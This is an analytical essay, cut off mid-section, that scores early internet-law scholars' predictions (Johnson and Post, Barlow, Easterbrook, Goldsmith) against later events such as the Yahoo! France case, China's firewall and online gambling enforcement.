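# How well early internet law scholarship predicted the problems that arose

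## The early scholars and how to score their predictions

Cyberlaw is the legal scholarship and teaching on the internet that took shape in the mid-1990s, mostly in American law schools. Between about 1991 and 2006, a small group of its founders published claims about how computer networks would strain existing law and how courts, legislatures and firms would respond. Some expected national governments to lose control over what people did online. Others expected existing legal doctrines to adapt easily to the internet. Most of these claims can now be checked against later events. The results are also relevant to newer work in which lawyers and policy researchers propose rules for problems they expect from artificial intelligence.

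### The network and the people who wrote about it

The internet these scholars described was small and growing extremely fast. A United States District Court found in 1996 that it had linked fewer than 300 computers in 1981, more than a million by 1993 and more than 9.4 million by the time of the ruling, about 60 percent of them in the United States. Only 14 percent of American adults had access in 1995, according to Pew Research Center, while 87 percent used the internet in 2014. Pew's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, also from 1995, found that e-mail was the only feature people used regularly and that consumers had yet to start buying things online. Only 21 percent of online Americans had used the World Wide Web in 1995, but Pew found that 73 percent had by October 1996. So a scholar who wrote in 1994 about online shopping, or about firms tracking their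 customers, was describing things that had barely begun.

Few of the early writers had special training in the subject. *The Internet and the Persistence of Law* (Hughes 2003) describes the first wave as mostly experts in American constitutional, criminal, commercial and copyright law, with few specialists in international or comparative law. That mix was odd for a network that crosses borders, though less so when most of the computers were in the United States. David Johnson was a Washington lawyer who had helped draft the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that defends civil liberties online. His frequent co-author David Post taught law at Temple University and had earlier taught anthropology.

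They also read one another's drafts. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, thanked Johnson for discussions, and one of Lessig's research assistants was Timothy Wu, later a well-known internet scholar. Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, thanked Lessig and Jack Goldsmith for comments, although the whole article is an attack on Goldsmith. So when several of these people made the same forecast, it should not count as several independent forecasts.

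### Two camps

Post gave the two sides the names that lasted. An exceptionalist holds that the internet differs enough from earlier media to need new legal principles or institutions. An unexceptionalist holds that existing principles can handle online activity as they handle mail or the telephone. Goldsmith had called his opponents "regulation skeptics", and Post wanted a less loaded label.

Much of the quarrel was about jurisdiction, meaning a state's authority to make rules for conduct, to judge disputes about it and to enforce the result. Johnson and Post had argued that the network needed, and could create, a law of its own. Goldsmith replied that people in one country had long caused trouble in another, and that lawyers had tools for dealing with it. The two sides also disagreed about which differences between the internet and older forms of communication mattered. Post pointed out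 that an online seller can send an offer to several million people at once, at almost no cost, which nobody can do by letter or smoke signal. Goldsmith did not dispute the speed or the reach, but he argued that they did not change the legal question.

Michael Madison, writing for Jotwell in 2012, thought that "cyberspace is different" and "no, it isn't" had more or less defined the field ever since, and that later scholars could only take positions in between. Hughes had already described some of that middle ground. By his account, exceptionalists said either that law would not work online at all or that the online world would become its own jurisdiction. Practitioners and policy makers were meanwhile doing what he called translation, looking for legal tools that would strike roughly the same balance of interests online as the law already struck elsewhere.

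*Against Cyberlaw*, by Sommer, made the fullest case for unexceptionalism. He argued that the steam engine probably transformed American law, yet no one ever practised "steam law", because technology affects law through social practices such as markets, work and family life, and legal fields follow those practices. He also expected change to be slow, and noted that the American statute on bank wire transfers dates from 1989 and codified well over a century of practice. Sommer denied only that many new legal principles would come. Hughes reported that California legislators introduced four internet-related bills in 1994 and 258 in the 1999–2000 session, but this does not show that Sommer was wrong, because the figures compare a single year with a two-year session and a bill is not a new legal principle.

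### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago Law School, told a Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that internet law should not exist as a subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) takes its title from a former dean, Gerhard Casper, who was proud that the school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races, veterinary care and kicks. But Easterbrook argued that a student who reads every case about horse kicks will not learn much about torts, the law of civil wrongs, and will understand even the horse cases less well than someone who took the general course. He thought the same was true of computers, so lawyers should develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to networks.

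His other argument was that lawyers' beliefs about computers, and their predictions about new technology, were "highly likely to be false". He included himself, and expected what he knew about cyberspace to be out of date in five years, if not five months. His evidence was the photocopier. Although the machine was familiar, no one could say in general terms when a researcher was allowed to copy a journal article, and the Supreme Court had once split four to four on the question. Since the law had not caught up with photocopiers, he saw little chance of it keeping up with something that changed so much faster.

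He therefore advised lawmakers to do "by and large, nothing", or failing that, to carry on as before. He made exceptions for clearer rules, property rights where none existed (in internet domain names, for instance), and institutions through which authors and users could bargain.

Easterbrook claimed that general law suffices and that lawyers forecast technology badly. Either claim could be false even if the other were true. A scholar might perfectly foresee a problem that ordinary tort law can handle, or foresee nothing useful and still see legislators write new rules.

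The two claims are also in tension, because the idea that most online behaviour fits easily under existing property principles is itself a lawyer's belief about computers. Easterbrook had a partial answer, since he wanted lawmakers to choose starting rules that private parties could easily reverse if the rules proved wrong. He therefore wanted authors to have the right to control electronic distribution of their works. An author can give that right away, but if a statute cancels it, authors can regain it only against people with whom they have a contract.

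Easterbrook also did not follow his own advice about prediction. He said China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the rest of the network. Seven years later, Hughes named free expression as the area where national laws were least likely to converge, and listed China with Saudi Arabia as a state whose restrictions Europeans would find wholly unacceptable. By then China was second only to the United States in internet traffic. Easterbrook's forecast was wrong, but it is awkward to score because each false prediction by a lawyer supports his claim that lawyers' predictions about new technology are likely to be false.

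Lessig, then his colleague at Chicago, remembered an awkward silence and some polite applause. Lessig answered in print that people can learn something about law in general from cyberspace, because it shows that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture means the built world or, online, the software and hardware, which he called code. People write that code and can rewrite it, so cyberspace "has no nature" that puts it beyond regulation, and governments can regulate it indirectly by changing the code.

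### Predictions, warnings and proposals

Testing Easterbrook's claim about lawyers requires deciding what counts as a prediction. The early literature mixes several kinds of statement, sometimes in one paragraph.

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, which later events can show to be true or false. A warning is a claim that something will happen unless people act to stop it. A proposal recommends a rule, usually on the basis of a forecast. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a prediction and a proposal in a 1994 magazine article. He wrote that digital technology was erasing the legal jurisdictions of the physical world and replacing them with something "perhaps permanently lawless". He also wrote that CompuServe, an online service that music publishers were suing over its users' uploads, probably should not be held responsible for them.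 Later events can refute the prediction. They can also show what happens when the law doesn't hold companies like CompuServe responsible, but whether it should is partly a question of values.

Warnings need more care to score, because a successful warning looks like a failed prediction. Sommer feared that legislators would hastily enact someone's guess about the future and then find the statute very hard to repeal. If they heeded his warning, the absence of bad statutes would not show that he had been wrong. Scoring a warning fairly requires finding out whether anyone acted on it, and then looking for places where no one did.

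### Four questions

For each prediction there are four things to ask:

1. Did the problem arise?
2. Did it arise by the mechanism the scholar described? Someone who gets the outcome right for the wrong reason has been lucky, and will probably give bad advice about the next case.
3. Did it arise when the scholar expected?
4. Did the scholar's preferred remedy work, where someone tried it?

Each answer can be right, partly right, wrong or undecided. "Undecided" covers outcomes that are still open and points on which the scholar made no claim.

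A small example is Johnson's short 1994 piece on the future of the Net as it concerned lawyers, which offered ten hypotheses. Most of them survive in Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, a collection of more than 4,200 statements made by about a thousand people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. One hypothesis, which the database lists under privacy and surveillance, is that using the Net leaves electronic footprints, that this data will make people easier to track as more of them use the Net more often, and that disputes over privacy will intensify.

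Johnson was soon proved right about the problem. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, sent Congress a report on online privacy. By 1999 Lessig was describing online shops that recorded which pages visitors opened, and for how long, without the visitors noticing.

Johnson's explanation of how digital footprints accumulate is only partly right. Johnson treated them as a by-product that grows as people go online more, and didn't consider the people who would build tools to collect them. Lessig saw that whether a transaction leaves a trace depends on how someone wrote the software. Some places online recorded a link to the individual by default, and others did so only if the individual wanted it.

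On timing he is undecided and will remain so, because he gave no date. He offered no remedy either.

That makes one right, one partly right and two blanks, a respectable score for three sentences, but an easy one to earn. At least seven of Johnson's ten hypotheses forecast more disputes, whether over contracts, access, privacy, jurisdiction or the confusion of new users. With the number of connected computers growing about ninefold in three years, more disputes were close to certain. His forecast about tracking deserves more credit than the rest because it named a cause that not everyone could see in 1994. Any score on the problem question should also account for how surprising the claim was when it was made.

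### What the scores leave out

The best-known articles are a biased sample because scholars still read them for their influence, which doesn't make them accurate. Lessig's reply to Easterbrook still appears among the readings in H2O's *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Johnson and Post's article is the second most-cited intellectual property article of all time, according to Post's biography at the magazine Reason, and its central claim is among the most disputed in the field. Bold claims draw replies, which raise citation counts whether or not the claims hold up. A commenter on *disappointment in the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that publishers pick the most exciting forecasts, so any prediction that reaches you is probably wrong. That is too strong for law reviews, where a careful article can also become famous.

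The Elon database includes less prominent people than the canon does, but fame still shaped the sample, because the researchers started with a list of 200 "Internet personalities" and searched for what those people had said. Elon University also warns that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote books of forecasts, are slightly over-represented. The database does not grade the statements as accurate or mistaken.

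Almost nobody gave odds or dates, which also makes the predictions hard to score. The student researchers worked with a list of words that tend to signal a prediction, and the most common, according to Elon University, was "will". Calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true, can't be measured for people who stated no confidence. The scholars could have made their predictions easier to score by including a number and a year. One forecast that did so appears in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court's 1997 decision on indecency online, which repeated a government estimate that as many as 40 million people used the internet and that the figure would reach 200 million by 1999.

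Without those, a lot depends on how strictly the scorer reads. The same LessWrong commenter read an old list of technology forecasts strictly and accepted only two out of 31. A generous reader would accept many more. Generous scoring helps vague forecasts most, so it is fairer to hold scholars to the words they used and to mark a point undecided when the words do not settle it.

Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Post illustrated it with an imaginary conversation between two law professors on a New York street corner in about 1900. One says that the telegraph changes everything and that the rules of jurisdiction will need rewriting. The other replies that a contract made by telegraph is no different from one made by post, and that settled law forbids California to exercise jurisdiction over people outside its borders. The sceptic had the law of 1900 on his side, but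 over the following decades courts came to accept that a state may regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects at home. Post argued that such shifts are hard to spot while they are happening, even though they look easy to spot afterwards. He meant this as a warning to unexceptionalists, but it also applies to anyone who now finds the exceptionalists' mistakes obvious.

One partial guard is to ask who disagreed at the time. In 1994 Barlow wrote of permanent lawlessness, while Johnson wrote that there was sure to be more order on the Net, since there could hardly be less. Both were intelligent, close to the subject and active in the same organisation, and a reader that year had no easy way to choose between them.

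## The prediction that national law would lose its hold online

By 1996 Johnson had a theory of where order on the Net would come from, in which national governments had only a supporting role. He and Post published it as "Law and Borders: The Rise of Law in Cyberspace" in the *Stanford Law Review*, and again that May in the online journal *First Monday*. The article is partly a proposal, but it also contains unqualified predictions about what governments would fail to do.

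### Four ties between law and territory

Johnson and Post began by asking why law follows borders at all, and used trademarks as their running example. Brazilian law governs the sign over a restaurant in Rio de Janeiro, and they gave four reasons why that makes sense:

- Power: Brazil can physically enforce its rules against people and property in Brazil.
- Effects: the sign matters to diners in Rio and hardly at all to a restaurant of the same name in Oslo.
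- Legitimacy: the people who live under Brazilian law are the people whose consent justifies it.
- Notice: anyone who crosses the frontier knows that the rules have changed.

They then argued that the network breaks all four ties. Messages cross borders in volumes that no government can inspect, and American customs officials had already given up asking people to declare the value of material they sent by modem. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium or Belize does. No local population has a better claim than any other to make rules for a site that is open to everyone. Users get no notice of crossing a border, because they generally do not know where a server is, and a ".uk" address may belong to a machine outside the United Kingdom.

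The claims about power and notice are mostly factual, while the claim about legitimacy is mostly about who ought to rule. Later events could therefore refute the first two without refuting the third, which is roughly what happened.

Johnson and Post proposed recognising a different border, made of screens and passwords, and treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law. They argued that nobody enters it by accident, and that a CompuServe subscriber can find CompuServe's terms of service more easily than he can guess whether Germany or Tennessee will take legal action against him. Their historical model was the law merchant, the rules that medieval traders developed for themselves because local lords understood land better than trade. Governments would defer to online rule-making unless it touched their vital interests. Johnson and Post extended this deference even to fraud, answering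 "clearly no" to whether Minnesota could prohibit a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money) on a web page based in the Cayman Islands. They trusted the people who ran online systems to keep fraud out.

Four of their claims are testable:

- Efforts to control the flow of data across borders are "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that want to take part in global commerce.
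- Banking and securities regulators "seem likely to lose their battle" to apply local rules to a global market.
- Filters and electronic barriers "will likely fail as well", because a determined user can make his connection appear to come from somewhere else.
- Online communities will write and enforce their own rules, and new ways of resolving disputes "seem certain to prosper".

### Barlow's Declaration

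Barlow hedged much less. In February 1996 Congress passed a law against indecency online, and he responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the governments of the industrial world, which he called "weary giants of flesh and steel", that they had no sovereignty online and no methods of enforcement worth fearing. He named seven countries, among them China, France and the United States, that were putting up guard posts at the frontiers of cyberspace. He predicted that these might work "for a small time" but would fail once digital media covered the world.

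Barlow later said he knew that a forecast can help to bring about what it describes. "So I predicted Utopia", he went on, hoping to give freedom a head start before technology delivered the means of total control. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted these remarks in a passage that Boyle (2019) reprinted in *The Past and Future of the Internet*, the introduction to a collection of essays in Barlow's memory. On that account the Declaration was advocacy written as a forecast, and marking it wrong seems a little pedantic. But readers in 1996 could not tell which sentences he meant as forecasts, and the one about guard posts certainly reads like one.

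In the Declaration, Barlow declared his virtual self immune to governments while continuing to "consent to your rule over our bodies". This is also the weak point of the theory that national law would lose its hold online, because governments can enforce their laws against the people behind virtual selves and against companies' offices and bank accounts.

### The Yahoo! case

The best-known test of this prediction was a court case in Paris. In April 2000 a French anti-racist organisation, LICRA, complained to Yahoo! in California about Nazi objects on its auction pages. French law forbids the display of such objects. LICRA then sued, and a French union of Jewish students joined the case. On 22 May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo! to make it impossible for people in France to reach the auctions. Yahoo! replied that its servers and audience were American and that it had no technical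 means of complying fully, which was close to Johnson and Post's argument.

Gomez asked three experts whether a website could identify its French users. They were Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, and Cerf had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces their reasoning. A site receives the numerical address of every computer that connects to it, and access providers assign these addresses from blocks that specialist firms can trace. The French association of access providers reported that 20.57 percent of connections used addresses that did not look French, and a survey had found that 87 percent of home users went online through one of its members. Multiplying the remaining 79 percent by 87 percent gives about 69, and the experts concluded that a website could correctly place some 70 percent of French users.

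The other users were hard to locate, mostly for ordinary reasons. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, large companies routed their staff through private networks, and some people used "anonymizer" sites to hide their address. Laurie and Wallon suggested asking anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, and estimated that combining this with locating people by address would identify close to 90 percent. Cerf objected that users could lie and that many would resent the question. But the judge recorded that at the hearing Cerf had accepted the report's figures for locating people by address.

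Gomez had a better argument than the percentages, which was that Yahoo! was already identifying visitors from France to show them advertisements in French. It could also find out where a buyer wanted goods delivered. And it already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals, so extending the ban to Nazi-related objects would cost it very little. On 20 November he gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. News On 6's *Yahoo! Ordered To Block French Users* (2000), an Associated Press report, put the daily penalty at about $13,000 and the number of Nazi-related objects on the site at nearly 2,000.

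Yahoo! did not pursue an appeal. In December it asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable, and in early 2001 it banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), Yahoo! insisted that it had adopted the ban for its own reasons. The American trial judge found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and swastika stamps still on sale after the ban, and ruled that the First Amendment prevented enforcement of the French orders in the United States. The appeals court then threw the case out, three judges because they thought the dispute was not ready for decision and three because they thought the court had no authority over the French groups. By then no French court had imposed a penalty, and LICRA was content not to ask for one as long as Yahoo! maintained its current level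 of compliance.

Yahoo! won an argument about the First Amendment, but the French plaintiffs still got most of what they wanted. *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, argues that Yahoo! gave in because France could seize its French assets, according to Kerr's review of the book, *Enforcing Law Online* (2007). The court record contains only the company's denial, but the timing makes the denial hard to believe. The ban also applied to Americans, which fits Johnson and Post's separate warning that every state could end up claiming authority over every website.

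### Filters, and the people who get round them

The experts' anonymizer sites were what Johnson and Post had in mind when they wrote that filters would fail. They were right that a determined user could get through, but that did not mean the filter had failed. Lessig had made this objection in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*, writing that a regulation "need not be absolutely effective to be sufficiently effective". Geist (2003) quoted the line in *Cyberlaw 2.0* to explain why so many firms were buying tools that located their visitors imperfectly. One vendor, Quova, claimed to identify the right country 98 percent of the time and the right city 85 percent. The online film distributor CinemaNow used location tools because its licences varied by country. Johnson and Post had pictured governments trying to force borders onto a network unsuited to them, but had not expected businesses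 to want borders too.

China is the hardest case for Johnson and Post's theory. According to Kerr's summary of Goldsmith and Wu, China had more than 100 million internet users in 2005, a firewall that blocked traffic to and from prohibited foreign addresses, and an internal system that screened out forbidden words and deleted critical comments. Some of the equipment came from American companies such as Cisco. Johnson and Post had allowed for censorship in countries that did not care about global commerce, but they wrote that a government that wanted to block specific material would have to outlaw all access to the Net or try to impose its will on the whole of it. China did neither, and it kept filtering after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter of goods. Kerr thought in 2007 that it was too early to tell whether China's effort would succeed.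 Nearly twenty years later, the firewall is still in place and China has more than a billion people online.

People evade such controls, mostly with a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts a user's traffic and passes it through a server elsewhere, so that websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. When Britain, which does not ban VPNs, began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, VPN apps reached the top of Apple's British download chart within days. This was the mechanism Johnson and Post described, operating on a large scale.

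Governments less willing to accept circumvention have targeted VPNs themselves. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 at the authorities' demand. Russia has pressed Apple to do the same, and since September 2025 it has fined people who deliberately search for material on its list of extremist content and treated VPN use as an aggravating factor in crimes. Kerr suggested that the success of an online law depends partly on how much compliance it needs and on who is ahead in the technical arms race at the time. Censorship meant to show most citizens the approved version of events can work despite a good deal of evasion, but a law meant to keep every fifteen-year-old away from pornography cannot.

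### Gambling and finance

Johnson and Post's examples of local overreach included two claims they thought would fail. Minnesota's attorney general claimed authority over gambling on foreign web pages, and New Jersey's securities regulator claimed the right to shut down any offending page that people in the state could reach.

Regulators rarely managed to shut down foreign websites, so they turned to what Goldsmith and Wu called intermediaries, firms such as access providers, search engines and card companies that carry or support other people's activity. Regulators could not reach a gambling site in the Caribbean, but they could usually reach the bank that moved its customers' money. In 2006 Congress banned the processing of payments for unlawful online gambling. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest poker sites serving Americans, all based abroad, and seized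 the sites' web addresses. The owners of Sealand, a disused sea fort off the English coast, offered to host data there beyond the reach of any government, but the venture failed partly because other companies would not deal with the businesses it sheltered.

Offshore bookmakers still take American bets, so enforcement is incomplete. More importantly, legal online gambling came to depend on where players are. Nevada's 2001 law let regulators license online gambling only once they were satisfied that the systems could give reasonable assurance of players' locations. Since the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018, betting apps have checked each customer's location and refused bets from states where they cannot legally accept them.

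In finance, too, regulators have controlled firms better than Johnson and Post expected, but they have had less success against fraudsters. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that for years declined to name a headquarters, pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American financial laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. The forecast looks much more accurate for small fraudsters with no assets to seize. Americans reported losing $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That total includes domestic frauds, but it does not suggest that the people who run online systems have kept crime out.

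### What became of self-government

Johnson and Post chose as their test case the domain name system, which matches names such as "stanford.edu" to numerical addresses. Engineers had built it by consensus, and Johnson and Post expected it to develop its own legal institutions.

Radin and Wagner (1998), in *The Myth of Private Ordering*, doubted that online communities could govern themselves without a state. They argued that contracts and property depend on someone who can deal with fraud and duress, and that a community that polices itself by custom offers no recourse to a member it treats unfairly. Custom had been enough to govern domain names while they were free and nobody fought over them. But registrations rose from about 157,000 in October 1995 to more than two million by early 1998, and in 1998 Compaq reportedly paid $3 million for "altavista.com". Speculators were registering companies'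 trademarks as domain names to sell to those companies.

That same year Jon Postel, the computer scientist who managed the system, asked the operators of eight of its regional root servers to recognise his own machine as the master copy, and all agreed. Ira Magaziner, a White House official, threatened to sue, and Postel backed down. In November the American government handed the system to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation, on terms the government had set.

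ICANN's system for domain-name disputes looks much like Johnson and Post's proposal. Since 1999, everyone who registers a ".com" name has agreed by contract to arbitration if a trademark owner complains of bad faith. The panels apply one set of rules worldwide and can transfer the name without any court. The World Intellectual Property Organization alone received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024. But the loser can still take the dispute to a national court, Congress passed its own statute on such disputes in 1999, and the US government formally supervised ICANN until 2016. The system therefore governs itself with the permission of national governments, though after a quarter of a century it would be unfair to call it a failure.

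Johnson and Post also predicted that system operators would rule through terms of service and enforce them by "banishment", as large platforms now do every day. They assumed that unhappy users could easily move to another service, and that operators would discuss the rules with users in a principled way. eBay relied on trust and informal dispute resolution when it began in 1995, but its approach changed as it grew. Goldsmith and Wu found that it had 800 security staff who worked closely with the police, and that it avoided Russia because the courts there did not reliably uphold contracts.

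### The defence and the reversal

Geist divided cyberlaw into two versions. In the first, the internet had no borders and national laws applied only within their own countries. In the second, the internet has borders and national laws reach across them. DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, complained in 2002 that "only" 43 percent of Canadian access providers had obeyed its takedown notices, which rested on American copyright law. Geist replied that many Canadians might object to even one percent. He also noted that governments in the 1990s had chosen to stand back. The Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead, and Europe followed within a week. For a few years this restraint looked like the powerlessness that Johnson and Post had described.

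In 2002 Post still called himself an "unrepentant Exceptionalist". He asked readers to imagine a map with a light for every event that affects Singapore. In 1450 the lights would cluster around Singapore, and in 1950 they would still mark out its borders fairly well, but a map of online events in 2002 would show lights scattered everywhere. When so many acts have effects in so many places, he argued, a rule that lets each country regulate whatever affects it no longer settles whose law applies. In *Governing Cyberspace* (2008), he granted that ordinary law "is also law in cyberspace" and focused on whose law it should be.

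That argument is better than the one about futility. It defends the claims about effects and legitimacy but offers little support for the claim about power. Stanford held a conference on the article in 2016, and the announcement, which Post shared in *'Law, Borders, and Speech' conference at Stanford on Monday*, described the article's core questions as "largely unanswered". That was fair for the question of legitimacy, but governments had already shown several times that they had the power to enforce their laws online.

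Kerr offered one reason why clever people got that question wrong. Barlow belonged to the WELL, an online community that grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide for people who had moved to communes in the 1960s. Early members described the WELL's habits as though they were inherent to the internet. Johnson and Post relied on similar evidence, mainly mailing lists, newsgroups and subscription services.

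### The four questions

Conflicts over whose law applies online became common, as Johnson and Post predicted, but governments generally kept control. Where they lost it, the offenders were mostly small and anonymous, with few assets to seize.

Johnson and Post's explanation of why national law would lose its hold online was wrong on the main point. They focused on the messages, which are hard to stop, and neglected the people and companies at either end and the intermediaries between them. They did correctly predict how users would evade filters, though.

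"Law and Borders" (1996) gave no dates for its predictions, so their timing can't be judged, although the conflicts it predicted arose within four years. John Perry Barlow was wrong to predict that national controls would keep online content out for only "a small time", since China's have now lasted three decades.

The proposal to treat cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction was partly right. No government has recognised it as one. Domain-name arbitration comes closest to testing the idea, and it has worked for a narrow class of disputes in which the parties can still go to national courts.

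## The prediction that ordinary law would cope with borders

Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, wrote the most influential reply to Johnson and Post. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), he argued that existing legal tools made it possible and legitimate for countries to regulate online activity. He took no view on whether they should. Post found that law journals had cited the article nearly a hundred times by March 2002.

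### A novel sold in Singapore

Goldsmith asked readers to imagine Digitalbook.com, a Seattle company that sells digital books, including *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, through its website. Two customers buy the novel using e-mail addresses that don't show where they live. One is in Singapore, where (he supposed) selling the novel is a crime. The other is in London, where the sale infringes someone else's copyright and the company's terms break consumer protection law.

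Anyone who shared Johnson and Post's view would find this unfair, because the company had no way of knowing whose laws it was breaking. If it obeys Singapore's law and can't sort its customers by country, it has to withdraw the book everywhere, and then Singapore decides what Americans can buy. Lawyers call this a spillover, meaning an effect of one country's rule on what people in other countries can say, see or buy.

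Goldsmith replied that spillovers happen all the time. He cited a 1993 Supreme Court case about London reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies. They had jointly refused to sell certain kinds of cover to American insurers. English law allowed this, but the Court applied American antitrust law because the refusal affected the American market. If an English court had upheld the refusal, Americans would have felt the effects of English policy, so one country's law would have spilled over either way. By about the middle of the twentieth century, lawyers had given up the idea that each transaction has a single proper law, so he thought Johnson and Post were holding the internet to a standard that ordinary trade didn't meet either.

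Despite his title, he was happy to let people online write their own rules where laws are only defaults, which the parties to a deal can replace by contract. He proposed extending international commercial arbitration to these rules, so that private arbitrators would decide disputes and national courts would enforce the results. But criminal law and securities law bind people whatever they have agreed, and a libel or a fraudulent share offer can hurt someone who never joined the online community where it began.

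### Regulating whatever is within reach

A state that can't control a foreign website can still regulate the people and equipment within its borders that connect to it. Goldsmith expected states to regulate local users, access providers, hardware and software, and payment firms.

"Against Cyberanarchy", Jack Goldsmith's 1998 paper, was most accurate in predicting that governments would use payment firms to regulate foreign websites. Its only evidence for this was a lawsuit by an internet gambler against the credit card companies that had financed the bets. In 2006, the United States did what the paper predicted when it banned the processing of payments for illegal online gambling.

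He was right about access providers too. Germany had just made them liable if they knew about illegal material and failed to use reasonable means to block it, and Australia was about to follow. Courts or regulators in Britain, Australia, India and much of the European Union now routinely order access providers to block websites.

The prediction that governments would punish users was less accurate, at least in democracies. Goldsmith cited a bill that would have made it a crime for Americans to gamble online. Congress never passed it, and the online gambling law it passed in 2006 did not penalize gamblers. China does punish users, as Goldsmith noted.

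Regulating hardware has had mixed results. American regulators had recently required computers that could receive television to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes, but few parents ever used it. In 2009 China told manufacturers to supply filtering software called Green Dam with every new computer, then backed down the day before the deadline. Governments unexpectedly gained control over devices when phone makers began deciding which apps people could install. That is why Chinese and Russian officials took their complaints about VPNs to Apple.

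### CompuServe and sorting people by country

In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had offices, staff and servers in Germany, so it blocked the groups. It could not block them for Germans alone, so its customers worldwide lost access. Johnson and Post used the episode to show what happens when one country regulates the Net.

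Goldsmith thought their account ended too early. CompuServe soon gave its German customers software they could use to block the groups, and it began to look for a way to filter material only in Germany. Prosecutors then charged one of its executives with failing to install such filters. A court convicted him in May 1998, although by the end of the trial the prosecution had accepted that the company had lacked the technology and wanted an acquittal. An appeal court cleared him the following year.

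Goldsmith inferred that CompuServe had blocked the groups worldwide only because its tools were crude. He expected better and cheaper tools to come because parents, businesses and governments all wanted them. The evidence was thin at the time. Some adult websites asked customers to prove their age and location by fax or telephone, and one relied on a warning that listed the places where it did not allow downloads. He hoped for digital certificates that would prove a person's nationality or home, and for a labelling standard called PICS, which would let software sort websites by their ratings. Neither came into general use for this purpose. Websites instead located their visitors by network address, the method that the French court's experts assessed in the Yahoo! case two years later.

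He predicted the trend correctly but not the tool. A site owner can now download a free database that correctly identifies most visitors' countries. In 2012 Twitter, now X, began hiding posts in one country while leaving them up elsewhere. Since 2017 Google has chosen the national version of its search results by the user's location, whatever web address the user types. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Digitalbook.com could now automatically refuse to sell the novel in Singapore while still selling it in Seattle.

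### Post's reply on scale

Goldsmith wrote that online activity is "functionally identical" to dealings by post or telephone. Post answered that whether two things are identical depends on the question. For example, gravity and natural selection work the same way in the sea as on land, but sound travels differently, and a limb designed for one is not much use in the other. He thought Digitalbook.com and a high street bookshop are the same if the question is how they invest their profits, but differ if the question is whose law applies, because there are so many more cross-border dealings online.

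His example of settled law failing at scale came from copyright. In 1995 a critic of the Church of Scientology posted its founder's writings to an online discussion group, and the access provider Netcom copied them automatically, as did every other server that carried the group. Under existing law, Netcom and all those other servers would have infringed copyright, since neither ignorance nor lack of intent is a defence. The judge decided that this made no sense and found that Netcom was not directly liable.

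Post made the same argument about the rule that lets a country regulate whatever has substantial effects on its territory. He compared cross-border effects before the internet to an occasional bullet crossing a border, and those after it to shrapnel flying in from a thousand directions. Because reaching millions of people online costs almost nothing, he argued, the rule would make even the smallest website obey every country's laws at once. He also objected on principle that governments take their just powers from the consent of the governed, and a bookseller in Seattle never consented to be governed by Singapore.

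I find neither side's use of the evidence fully convincing here.

The Netcom case supports Goldsmith's view at least as much as Post's, because a trial judge adjusted an ordinary doctrine, which is how unexceptionalists expected the law to cope. Post also said little about enforcement, where Goldsmith's argument was strongest.

### Who has anything to fear from foreign law

In 1808 an English judge asked whether the island of Tobago could pass a law to bind the whole world. Goldsmith answered that it could, but that the law's effect would depend on whom Tobago could make obey it. A state can enforce its laws against people who are in its territory or have assets there. To enforce them against anyone else, it needs help from a foreign court or government. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and American courts had already refused to enforce an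 English libel judgment against a newspaper that the First Amendment would have protected. He concluded that almost all internet users would face no threat of liability abroad.

He allowed for one exception, someone who breaks a foreign law online and then travels to that country, but thought the risk was small. Within a year German police had arrested Fredrick Töben while he was visiting Mannheim. Töben, an Australian, had denied the Holocaust on a website hosted in Australia. Germany's highest criminal court ruled in 2000 that German law covered the site. In 2006 American agents arrested the British chief executive of the gambling company BetOnSports as he changed planes in Texas. Such arrests have been rare, so "almost all" still holds for people who run their own websites.

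### Orders that apply everywhere

Better location tools solve the bookseller's problem only if the court accepts a local block. Some courts have wanted more.

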